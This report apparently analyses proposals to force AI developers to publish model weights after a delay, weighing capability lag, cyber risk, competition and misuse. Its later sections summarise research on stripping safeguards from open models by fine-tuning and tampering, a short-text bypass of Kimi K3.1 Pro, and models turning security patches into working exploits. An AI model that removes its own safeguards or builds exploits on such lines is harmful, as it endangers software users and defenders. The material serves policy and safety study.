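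| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on a network | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Combined hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
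| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, alarmed Washington that summer (Tunguz, 2026). It was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. DeepSeek's R1 caused a similar stir in January 2025, when it was 130 days behind, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. If they are right, customers now have an open alternative for some of the work they pay for.

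Amodei and Masnick disagree about how much of this progress depends on distillation. The dates support Masnick's doubt that Moonshot AI had time to distil Kimi K3 from Fable 5. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and the US government's order kept it offline from 12 June until at least 1 July. Moonshot AI could therefore have used it for less than three weeks before launching Kimi K3. But it could have distilled an older model, such as the closed model whose score Kimi K3 matched, which had been available for more than two months by then.

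Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 also fits both readings. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the main run. Post-training is where a developer would most naturally use a rival's answers. But Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking in controlled environments, where a computer can score each attempt without a rival's answers. GLM-5.3 also beat the rivals it might have copied on CyberGym, which would have been difficult if it had only copied them. Distillation probably helps, but how long the lag would be without it is still a guess.

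If the US government stopped distillation and rivals fell further behind, the models released under any given deadline would be more valuable. A short deadline would also give rivals a current American model to distil, whereas their own models would probably have overtaken one released after twelve months.

### Working out what each deadline would release

Suppose that an open-weight model matches a closed one *L* months after its release, and that the law requires the closed model's weights *D* months after release. Publication then puts the public ahead by

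*L* − *D* months.

If open models take four to seven months to match closed ones, a three-month deadline would release a closed model's weights one to four months before an equally capable open model appeared. A twelve-month deadline would release them five to eight months after such a model appeared, and a 24-month deadline 17 to 20 months after.

Applying the deadlines to real models gives much the same result. In the table, "open equal" means the open-weight model that a tester rated about as good as the closed one.

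| Closed model | Open equal | Deadline | Weights due | Compared with the open equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2 in hacking, June 2026 | 3 months | May 2026 | About 1 month earlier |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, November 2026 | 3 months | December 2026 | About 4 weeks later |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2 in general ability, June 2026 | 12 months | December 2026 | About 6 months later |
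| A model from September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 in general ability, January 2025 | 24 months | September 2026 | About 20 months later |

Even after a delay of only three months, Fable 5.1 would have been no better than the models already public, at least in general ability. To ensure that each released model is better than those already public, a law would need to set a delay of a month or two, or no delay at all, as Gold proposes.

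The lag may change before any law takes effect, and the evidence on its direction is mixed. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk since 2025, while Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds that closed models are about 4.4 months ahead, but that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two trend lines are weak support for that forecast, especially when a single model such as Mythos Preview can jump seven months ahead of trend.

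Longer deadlines would become more useful if open models fell further behind closed ones. With a lag of 18 months, a twelve-month deadline would give the public a closed model's weights six months before an open model matched it, while a 24-month deadline would release them six months after. The lag could grow that long if the Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, which no American law could prevent. A closed model becomes an open-weight model once it is published, so a deadline that companies obeyed would keep the lag from growing much beyond the required delay, at least for models they had released. A twelve-month deadline would add little capability today, but it would protect against open models falling far behind.

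### What late publication would still add

Researchers could still learn a lot from a year-old model. GLM-5.2 may score as highly as GPT-5.2, but studying GLM-5.2 won't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved as it did with its many users. With GPT-5.2's weights, outsiders could check the developer's claims about its safeguards, look for faults the developer missed and compare it with its successors. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to weights.

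Some customers also want American models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, so a government department that won't use Chinese models waits about six months. A three-month deadline would shorten that wait by about three months. With a twelve-month deadline, the weights would come out about six months after an equally good American open-weight model. Even then, the department would have several models to choose from instead of depending on what Amazon decides to publish next.

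An old closed model might also keep a lead in particular skills. If the lag on private benchmarks better reflects the lag on unusual work, a twelve-month deadline would force the model's release only two to four months after open models had caught up on that work.

Most other users, however, would have little reason to choose a year-old model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. After twelve months, a user might therefore get the same ability from a home computer, while the newly published model would need a room full of servers. Open models of equal ability can also be cheaper to rent. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Opus figure includes any profit Anthropic makes, so other hosts might charge less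 for the same model, but probably still more than the DeepSeek price.

After 24 months, a general-purpose model would be useful mainly to researchers, historians and people attached to that particular model.

### What publishing GPT-6.2 Astra would release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. It would have to publish the model's weights in mid-February 2027 under a three-month deadline, or in November 2027 under a twelve-month deadline. If open models continue to trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, an open model will match Astra's hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

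On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the model's results on the institute's hardest cyber range. Earlier ranges had a weak point for the model to find. AISI and a security firm spent five months building Zero Energy without one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Half took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The model formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired its own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

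AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result is much closer to what someone with the published weights could do than to what an ordinary ChatGPT customer can do. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts more closely and gives them less help. Anyone with a private copy of the model could get round these protections.

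The test was still easier than many real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the earlier model, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra avoided detection 52% of the time, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A company with good defences and people monitoring them may therefore be able to stop such a model, but many organisations have neither.

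The usual lag may also be a poor guide to when an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in April, but GLM-5.2, released two months later, stalled at around step 11. Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. If an open model takes a year to match Astra, a three-month deadline would give attackers nine extra months with the model and defenders nine fewer months to prepare. A longer lag makes the deadline both more valuable to competitors and more dangerous.

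### How much time defenders would have

AISI, like Toner, treats the lag as a head start for defenders. Under a publication deadline, that head start ends when the closed model is published or when an open equal appears, whichever comes first. It therefore lasts

min(*L*, *D*) months.

If open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, a three-month publication deadline cuts defenders' head start to three months. A deadline of 12 or 24 months leaves it at four to seven months, because a comparable open-weight model is already available by then. Extending the deadline from 12 to 24 months therefore does almost nothing for defenders unless open-weight developers also have to wait, as Marks and Ngo propose.

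Defenders' work in 2026 suggests that a few months can be very useful for finding flaws. In February, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser, more than anyone had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. It then got early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits part of the increase to the company's engineers, who had become much better at directing the models and filtering out false alarms.

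*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November, major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

That optimism makes most sense for a browser maker with a large security team and automatic updates. Early access was also uneven. In April, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency had Mythos Preview but CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure, did not. Defenders also have to install the fixes. The programmer jyn, who thinks cheap open models are reducing the time defenders have left, considers this the hard part.

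Installing security fixes has become more urgent because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. When given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that took full control of the computer. Open-weight models can now do this too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla had already published these fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, so even someone who installed every update the day it arrived would have been exposed.

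A delay can't remove the danger that people will use a released model to turn new software fixes into attacks, because each fix reveals the flaw it repairs. It can help defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but after that they need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Z.ai, for example, delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This may have helped those partners, but the model could still turn new fixes into attacks two months later.

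KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defenders can reuse whatever stops one attack to stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a large hosting company can spread a defence to all its customers, while a hospital may have medical equipment that it can't update without the manufacturer.

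The effect on actual attacks is harder to judge. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly through cheap open models. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many victims had not fixed them in the time they already had.

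All of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI says that its results can't be applied to other skills.

### Models that improve after release

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a model can become more dangerous after its release. Z.ai released it in August, using the same base model as GLM-5.2 from June. GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models from February, while GLM-5.3, after further training, beat Fable 5 on one hacking test. The two comparisons use different tests, and Z.ai has more skill and computing power than most people who download a model. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so another well-equipped company or a government could have tried something similar.

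A model can also do more without further training if it has more time to work. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised the token budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, the length of hacking task the model could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months. A tester using a small budget could easily approve a model that would be much more useful to an attacker using a larger one.

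A regulator should test a model again shortly before its weights are due for publication, using the latest fine-tuning methods and a generous budget. Retesting matters most when the delay is short, because the published model may then be the strongest that anyone can download. After a twelve-month delay, an attacker would probably do better to improve a newer open-weight model, so publishing the old one adds less risk and, for the same reason, less competition.

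## Whether compelled publication would increase competition

Compelled publication would affect companies differently depending on whether they host models for paying users, build products on them, or train frontier models. More companies could host a leading model as soon as its weights were public, and those building products on it would depend less on its developer. Training a better model would still take a great many chips, and some companies might not try if they could use the leaders' work for free.

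### Training frontier models

A competitor with a leading model's weights could fine-tune the model, distil it or study its design, instead of spending months catching up. To get ahead, the competitor would still have to pay for its own training run. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites estimates that computing alone cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the model underlying R1, but that figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and outside analysts doubted the company's claims.

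In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the developers whose models were on sale through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to hundreds of models. By December 2025 there were 75 developers of open models and 10 of closed ones, and the number of closed-model developers had not grown since April. Open weights bring in new developers, but some of the 75 only modify other companies' models, and few could afford a frontier training run.

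Publication could even hurt the companies closest to catching up. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Z.ai fell 35% in two days and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%. Taboga warns that other news was moving markets that week, so nobody can say how much of this Kimi K3 caused. But the pattern makes sense, because a company that depends on selling a slightly weaker model will struggle when anyone can host a better one. A same-day publication rule would put it in that position every time a leading American developer released a model. Some of these companies might stop training models and host other developers' models instead.

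### Hosting models

Publication would increase competition most in hosting. Once a closed model's weights are public, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it and undercut the developer. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new hosts joined to offer open models. Most closed models had a single host, while 14 open models had at least ten.

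The chips needed to run large models remain scarce. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in a compressed format that uses just over half a byte per weight, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026). vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, which are among the most powerful AI chips on sale. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older Nvidia H100s, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total.

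At that price, one copy of Kimi K3 costs about $47,000 a month to run. The same money would buy about three billion tokens of output from Moonshot AI at its launch price of $15 per million, not counting charges for input. Only a heavy user could save money by renting the chips, so a small company would do better to pay a host.

Within days of the launch, Moonshot AI itself stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them all. If Anthropic had to publish Claude Fable 5.2, the companies best placed to sell it would be those that already had thousands of suitable chips.

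### Building products

Product builders have the most obvious reason to want an alternative to closed models, because their supplier is often also their competitor. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of Windsurf, a coding tool built partly on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, cut off Windsurf's access in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

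If Claude's weights had been public, Windsurf could have gone to another host. But how much this helped would have depended heavily on the length of the delay. A twelve-month publication deadline would have left Windsurf with a version of Claude from mid-2024 while its competitors used the current one, and programmers tend to move to new models quickly. Delayed publication would keep a company from losing access altogether, but it wouldn't replace access to the latest model.

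Product builders would also have to supply the rest of the product. Besides the surrounding software and the chips, Taboga lists search over current information and contractual promises about security and reliability. A hospital or bank usually wants a company it can hold responsible, which a downloaded file doesn't provide. Google has built Gemini into Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and a start-up would not gain those products' users from Gemini's weights. Free weights would help a start-up with a good idea and no bargaining power, but they would also help Google, which could put a competitor's model into its own products.

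### Prices and usage of existing open models

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same scores on standard tests. Prices for open models also changed about three times as often and varied widely between hosts of the same model, while closed models mostly kept their launch price until they were retired.

Prices would not necessarily fall by that 87% if a closed model's weights became public, because the models differ in ways the tests miss and a large frontier model may be expensive to run. The gap was smaller for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of tests on Kimi K3, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Kimi K3 was 29% to 57% cheaper, but it produced text at less than half their speed.

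For a long time, few customers took advantage of open models' lower prices. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study of OpenRouter by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by choosing better between open and closed models. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching and extrapolates from a site that handles about 1% of spending, so the real saving is probably smaller. Many companies have built software around one closed model, and some worry about open models' reliability or security. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

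Usage has changed a lot since then, as the table shows. The two OpenRouter studies use different counting methods. Demirer and colleagues also say in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%. Vercel, which routes requests from companies' software to AI models, counts only four Chinese developers as open.

| Data | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
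| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter | August 2025 | 45% | Not given |
| Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter | December 2025 | 25% | Not given |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

Open models' share can also jump from week to week. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that they reached a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August.

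The spending column matters more for competition. Until June 2026, open models did a lot of cheap work but took little revenue from closed developers. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found the same division, with closed models doing most of the valuable tasks. Then Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 began to win work from closed models at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Customers will evidently pay for an open model if it is close enough to the frontier. This favours a short publication deadline, since an old model would compete at the cheap end of the market.

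Competition from open models has not yet forced Anthropic to match their prices. In July, its tokens cost 4.4 times as much as the average across all other developers on Vercel, up from 3.4 times in June. The average price customers paid fell by 13.6%, but only because they moved work to cheaper models. A publication rule would put much more pressure on Anthropic's prices, because other hosts could sell the same model.

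### Whether the market needs intervention

Ramzanali and Wheeler think Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control something as essential as the railways once were. They want a law that would stop these companies from cutting off customers who compete with them, slowing those customers' service or using their data to build copycat products. Like the other equal-access proposals, this one would leave the weights secret.

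In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that regulators are trying to punish harm that hasn't happened. The large cloud companies supply AI developers with money and chips, but most developers deal with several of them, so no single cloud company can easily shut out the others. Barnett also notes that technology companies that look unbeatable often collapse quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared.

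The usage data mostly support Barnett on how quickly customers switch. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. On Vercel, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. However, Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they are more mobile than a company that has built its whole business around one supplier. Demirer and colleagues, who also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, found that even companies using several models usually gave more than 90% of their work to one.

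Spending is much more concentrated than usage. Anthropic received 65% of Vercel's spending in July on 30% of the tokens. A share that high could mean either that Anthropic has too much power or that it makes the best product. The Windsurf case is better evidence of a problem, because Anthropic refused a paying customer. But an equal-access rule forbidding such refusals would have fixed that immediately, and would have burdened Anthropic much less than publishing Claude. The competition case for compelled publication is therefore strongest if equal-access rules prove unenforceable, or if hosting prices stay high when only the developer can set them.

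### How penalties and thresholds affect developers

A publication law works only if companies would rather comply than pay the penalty or withdraw the model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, treats this choice as a mathematical game. The game is designed around laws such as the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some legal duties, so the penalty is the extra cost of keeping a model closed.

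A developer has already built a general-purpose model with performance α₀. A regulator announces an openness threshold θ and a penalty *p* for falling below it. A specialist company wants to adapt the model to a particular job, and it bargains with the developer over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, from ω = 0 (not released) to ω = 1 (everything public and no restrictions). Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Revenue equals the model's final performance, α₁.

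The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − *c*α₁(1 − ω) − *p*,

where it pays *p* only if ω is below θ. The developer's bargained share of the revenue is δ, and it loses more of this as the model becomes more open. In return, it gains some reputation, ε. It also pays to document and release the model (α₀ω), but saves on running costs (*c*) because users now run the model themselves. The specialist finds an open model cheaper to improve, and its best choice is

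α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω)/2.

The developer is indifferent between complying and staying closed when

*p* = θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁).

If the penalty is too low, the developer keeps its model closed and pays. The penalty needed to make it open the model rises with the openness threshold, because a more open model costs the developer more revenue. It also rises with the model's performance, because a strong model sells well without a specialist's help.

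Some invented numbers show how a regulator could get this wrong. Suppose α₀ is 1, the developer's share is fixed at one half, ε is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. Without a rule, the developer would stay closed and earn about 0.49.

| Threshold | Penalty | Payoff from complying | Payoff from staying closed | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.29 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Opens the model to 0.2 |
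| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.19 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.02 | −0.11 | Withdraws the model |

With a penalty of 0.3, doubling the threshold makes the model less open, because a developer that would have complied now prefers to pay. In the full game, the two companies also renegotiate their shares. This moves the cut-offs, but Qiu and colleagues find the same three outcomes. They recommend penalties that increase with a model's performance, since otherwise the strongest developers will treat the penalties as a business expense.

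For weak models, they find that a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements create enough extra revenue to share. For strong models, a rule can at most move money from the developer to the specialist, which then does more to improve the model. A duty to publish frontier weights falls under the second case. It might still be worth having, but legislators should not expect the developers to benefit.

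The game leaves out much of what matters for a publication deadline. It has one developer and one specialist, so no competing developers or independent hosts can bring prices down. It doesn't include safety. Because the developer has already paid for the model, a rule can't discourage it from building the next one. The developer also chooses openness only once, so publishing on the first day and publishing a year later are the same in the game.

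### What a developer would earn before publication

The effect of a delay on investment depends on how fast a model's income falls. Assume, purely as an illustration, that a model's monthly revenue halves every six months after release. The share of its lifetime revenue that arrives within the first *D* months is then

1 − 2^(−*D*/6).

This comes to about 29% for a three-month deadline, 75% for twelve months and 94% for twenty-four. Under a same-day rule it is zero. The answer changes considerably if income falls faster or slower:

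| Revenue halves every | 3-month deadline | 12-month deadline | 24-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 6 months | 29% | 75% | 94% |
| 12 months | 16% | 50% | 75% |

The developer would keep some income after publication, since many customers would stay for its service, its tools or the convenience of not moving. The more income it keeps, the shorter the delay it needs to recover its development costs. Suppose that developing a model costs 60% of what it would earn, after running costs, if its weights stayed secret, and that this income halves every six months. The developer would need a delay of about eight months to break even if it earned nothing after publication, but only about two months if it kept half of its later income.

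The formula also assumes that income is highest on the first day. But Kimi K3's daily use on Vercel tripled between its launch week and the last week of July. If income usually climbs for a few months before it falls, a three-month deadline would leave the developer with less than 29% of the income.

Figures on how quickly use of a model declines are scarce. Vercel reports that 81% of the tokens it handled in July 2026 ran on models it had added in the previous six months. If total use were steady and new models kept arriving at the same rate, this would mean that a model's use halved about every two and a half months. But Vercel's total use is growing fast. If it had doubled every three months, the same 81% would imply a half-life of about fifteen months, because a new model can overtake an old one by attracting new use rather than taking the old model's customers.

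According to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and its gross profit in that time probably didn't cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. But if its revenue fell by half every six months, GPT-5 would have earned only 37% of its lifetime revenue by then, so it might still have paid for itself later.

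To test the assumption properly, a regulator would need each model's development cost and its monthly revenue and running costs from release to retirement. It would also need to know how much revenue a closed model lost when an equally good open one appeared. Developers have these figures, and a legislature could ask for them before choosing a deadline.

### Whether frontier spending would fall

Gold wants publication to slow the leading developers by reducing the reward for being first. Voluntary releases have not done this so far. Between January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and July 2026, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold, although their share of total use fell from 64% to 23%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Within days of Kimi K3's launch, Anthropic released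 Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3.

Taboga attributes the growth in chip sales partly to cheaper models, which led people to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues are more doubtful, because they found that when a host cut its price for a model by 1%, use of the model on that host rose by only slightly more than 1%. In the short run, that is too small a response for lower prices to raise total spending much. Either way, Nvidia's revenue is a poor measure of frontier development, because it includes chips for running models as well as training them.

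This evidence also comes from companies that could keep their own weights secret, which a same-day rule would forbid. Epoch AI notes that a company can justify losing money on one model because that model attracts customers and investors for the next. A permanent same-day rule would weaken that justification, since the next model would be public too. The rule would probably reduce spending more at Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling models, than at Google, which can earn money from a model through its other products.

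A twelve-month deadline would have a much weaker effect, since in the illustration it puts only a quarter of a model's revenue at risk.

Some of the money might go elsewhere instead of disappearing. Hosts would need more chips to serve the published models, and other companies would have more reason to buy their own hardware. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that long-term US bond yields tended to rise around open releases and fall around closed ones. This might reflect expectations that companies would borrow to buy such hardware, but the sample is small and other explanations fit as well.

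### Who would gain abroad

Foreign developers could also use the published weights, and some may already be training their models on the outputs of closed ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot AI has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained its Kimi K3 model on such data.

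Taboga gives two reasons why copying a model from its answers works less well than it might seem. Closed developers hide or summarise the reasoning that leads to an answer, which is the most useful part for training. And a copy that learns only from successful examples doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in a task of *T* steps is

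1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*.

An error rate of 0.1% per step therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one error in a thousand steps. A competitor with the weights would avoid both problems, because it could read all the reasoning and would have the original model, including whatever that model had learned about correcting itself.

Requiring same-day publication would therefore greatly help a company like Moonshot AI develop its models, but would also give its customers a better model to use instead. After a twelve-month delay, Moonshot would mainly learn from the older model's design. Either way, it would need enough chips to use what it learned, and the pause in Kimi subscriptions suggests that chips are harder for it to get than good weights.

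Foreign customers could gain even if Chinese developers did not. Australia and the Czech Republic have restricted DeepSeek's products on government systems, and many governments are reluctant to send confidential work to an American company's servers. These governments could run a published American model on their own machines. Nagle worries that poorer countries will otherwise rely on Chinese models, which would reduce American influence. Compelled publication would give those countries an alternative if the delay were short enough.

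## What open-weight releases have shown about misuse and safety

Anyone who downloads a model to compete with its developer can also use it to commit crimes. People have been downloading capable models since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how much harm and good this does. Most of that evidence comes from laboratory tests, because few people can clearly see what happens to a model after it is published.

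### Marginal risk

The harm from publishing a model is the difference between two possible futures, one in which the developer publishes the weights and one in which it doesn't. This difference is the publication's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them.

Suppose a fraudster uses a newly published model to write convincing emails in Polish. If older open models write them just as well, the fraudster would have used one of those, and publication has added almost nothing to the harm. Counting every crime committed with the model would therefore overstate the harm from publication, because some of those crimes would have happened anyway. Legislators considering a publication law should weigh the harm that publication would add against the benefits it would add.

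Attackers can usually send requests to a closed model through the developer's service. Publishing the weights gives them a copy without filters or monitoring, which helps them less if they can already get around the safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, found that fine-tuning could undo the safeguards of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and of an open DeepSeek model. But the developer of a closed model can stop selling fine-tuning if it discovers such a weakness.

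Small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

Similarly, if a law required OpenAI and Anthropic to publish equally capable models on the same day, each could truthfully say that its own release added almost no risk beyond the other's. A legislator should therefore estimate the marginal risk of the whole rule, compared with having no rule.

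### How well safeguards survive publication

Publication would add much less danger if published models kept refusing harmful requests, but tampering can make them comply. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. It applied nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 variations of each, and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant full, specific and convincing help. It counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models, including the five defended ones, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

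The 90% condition matters because tampering can damage a model. Without that condition, some models did not refuse harmful requests but may have lost too much capability to give useful help.

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when others test these defences, even the best last for only several hundred training steps. Resisting thousands of steps might not help much either, since an attacker could perhaps complete them in minutes for tens of dollars. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences designed to resist fine-tuning were also vulnerable to simpler attacks, though a combination of two defences did relatively well.

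The newest models have the same weakness. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed. Many users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after OpenAI published it.

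Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way resisted a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer.

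OpenAI had less success with a milder approach, roughly halving the share of several biological datasets in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to be abusive.

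AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before publishing the weights. If the ability is gone, removing it protects the public better than training the model to refuse. Outsiders can now check by trying to train the ability back in.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed releasing gpt-oss to do more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals, and tested how dangerous it could then become. They played the part of an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals with little loss of general ability, then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

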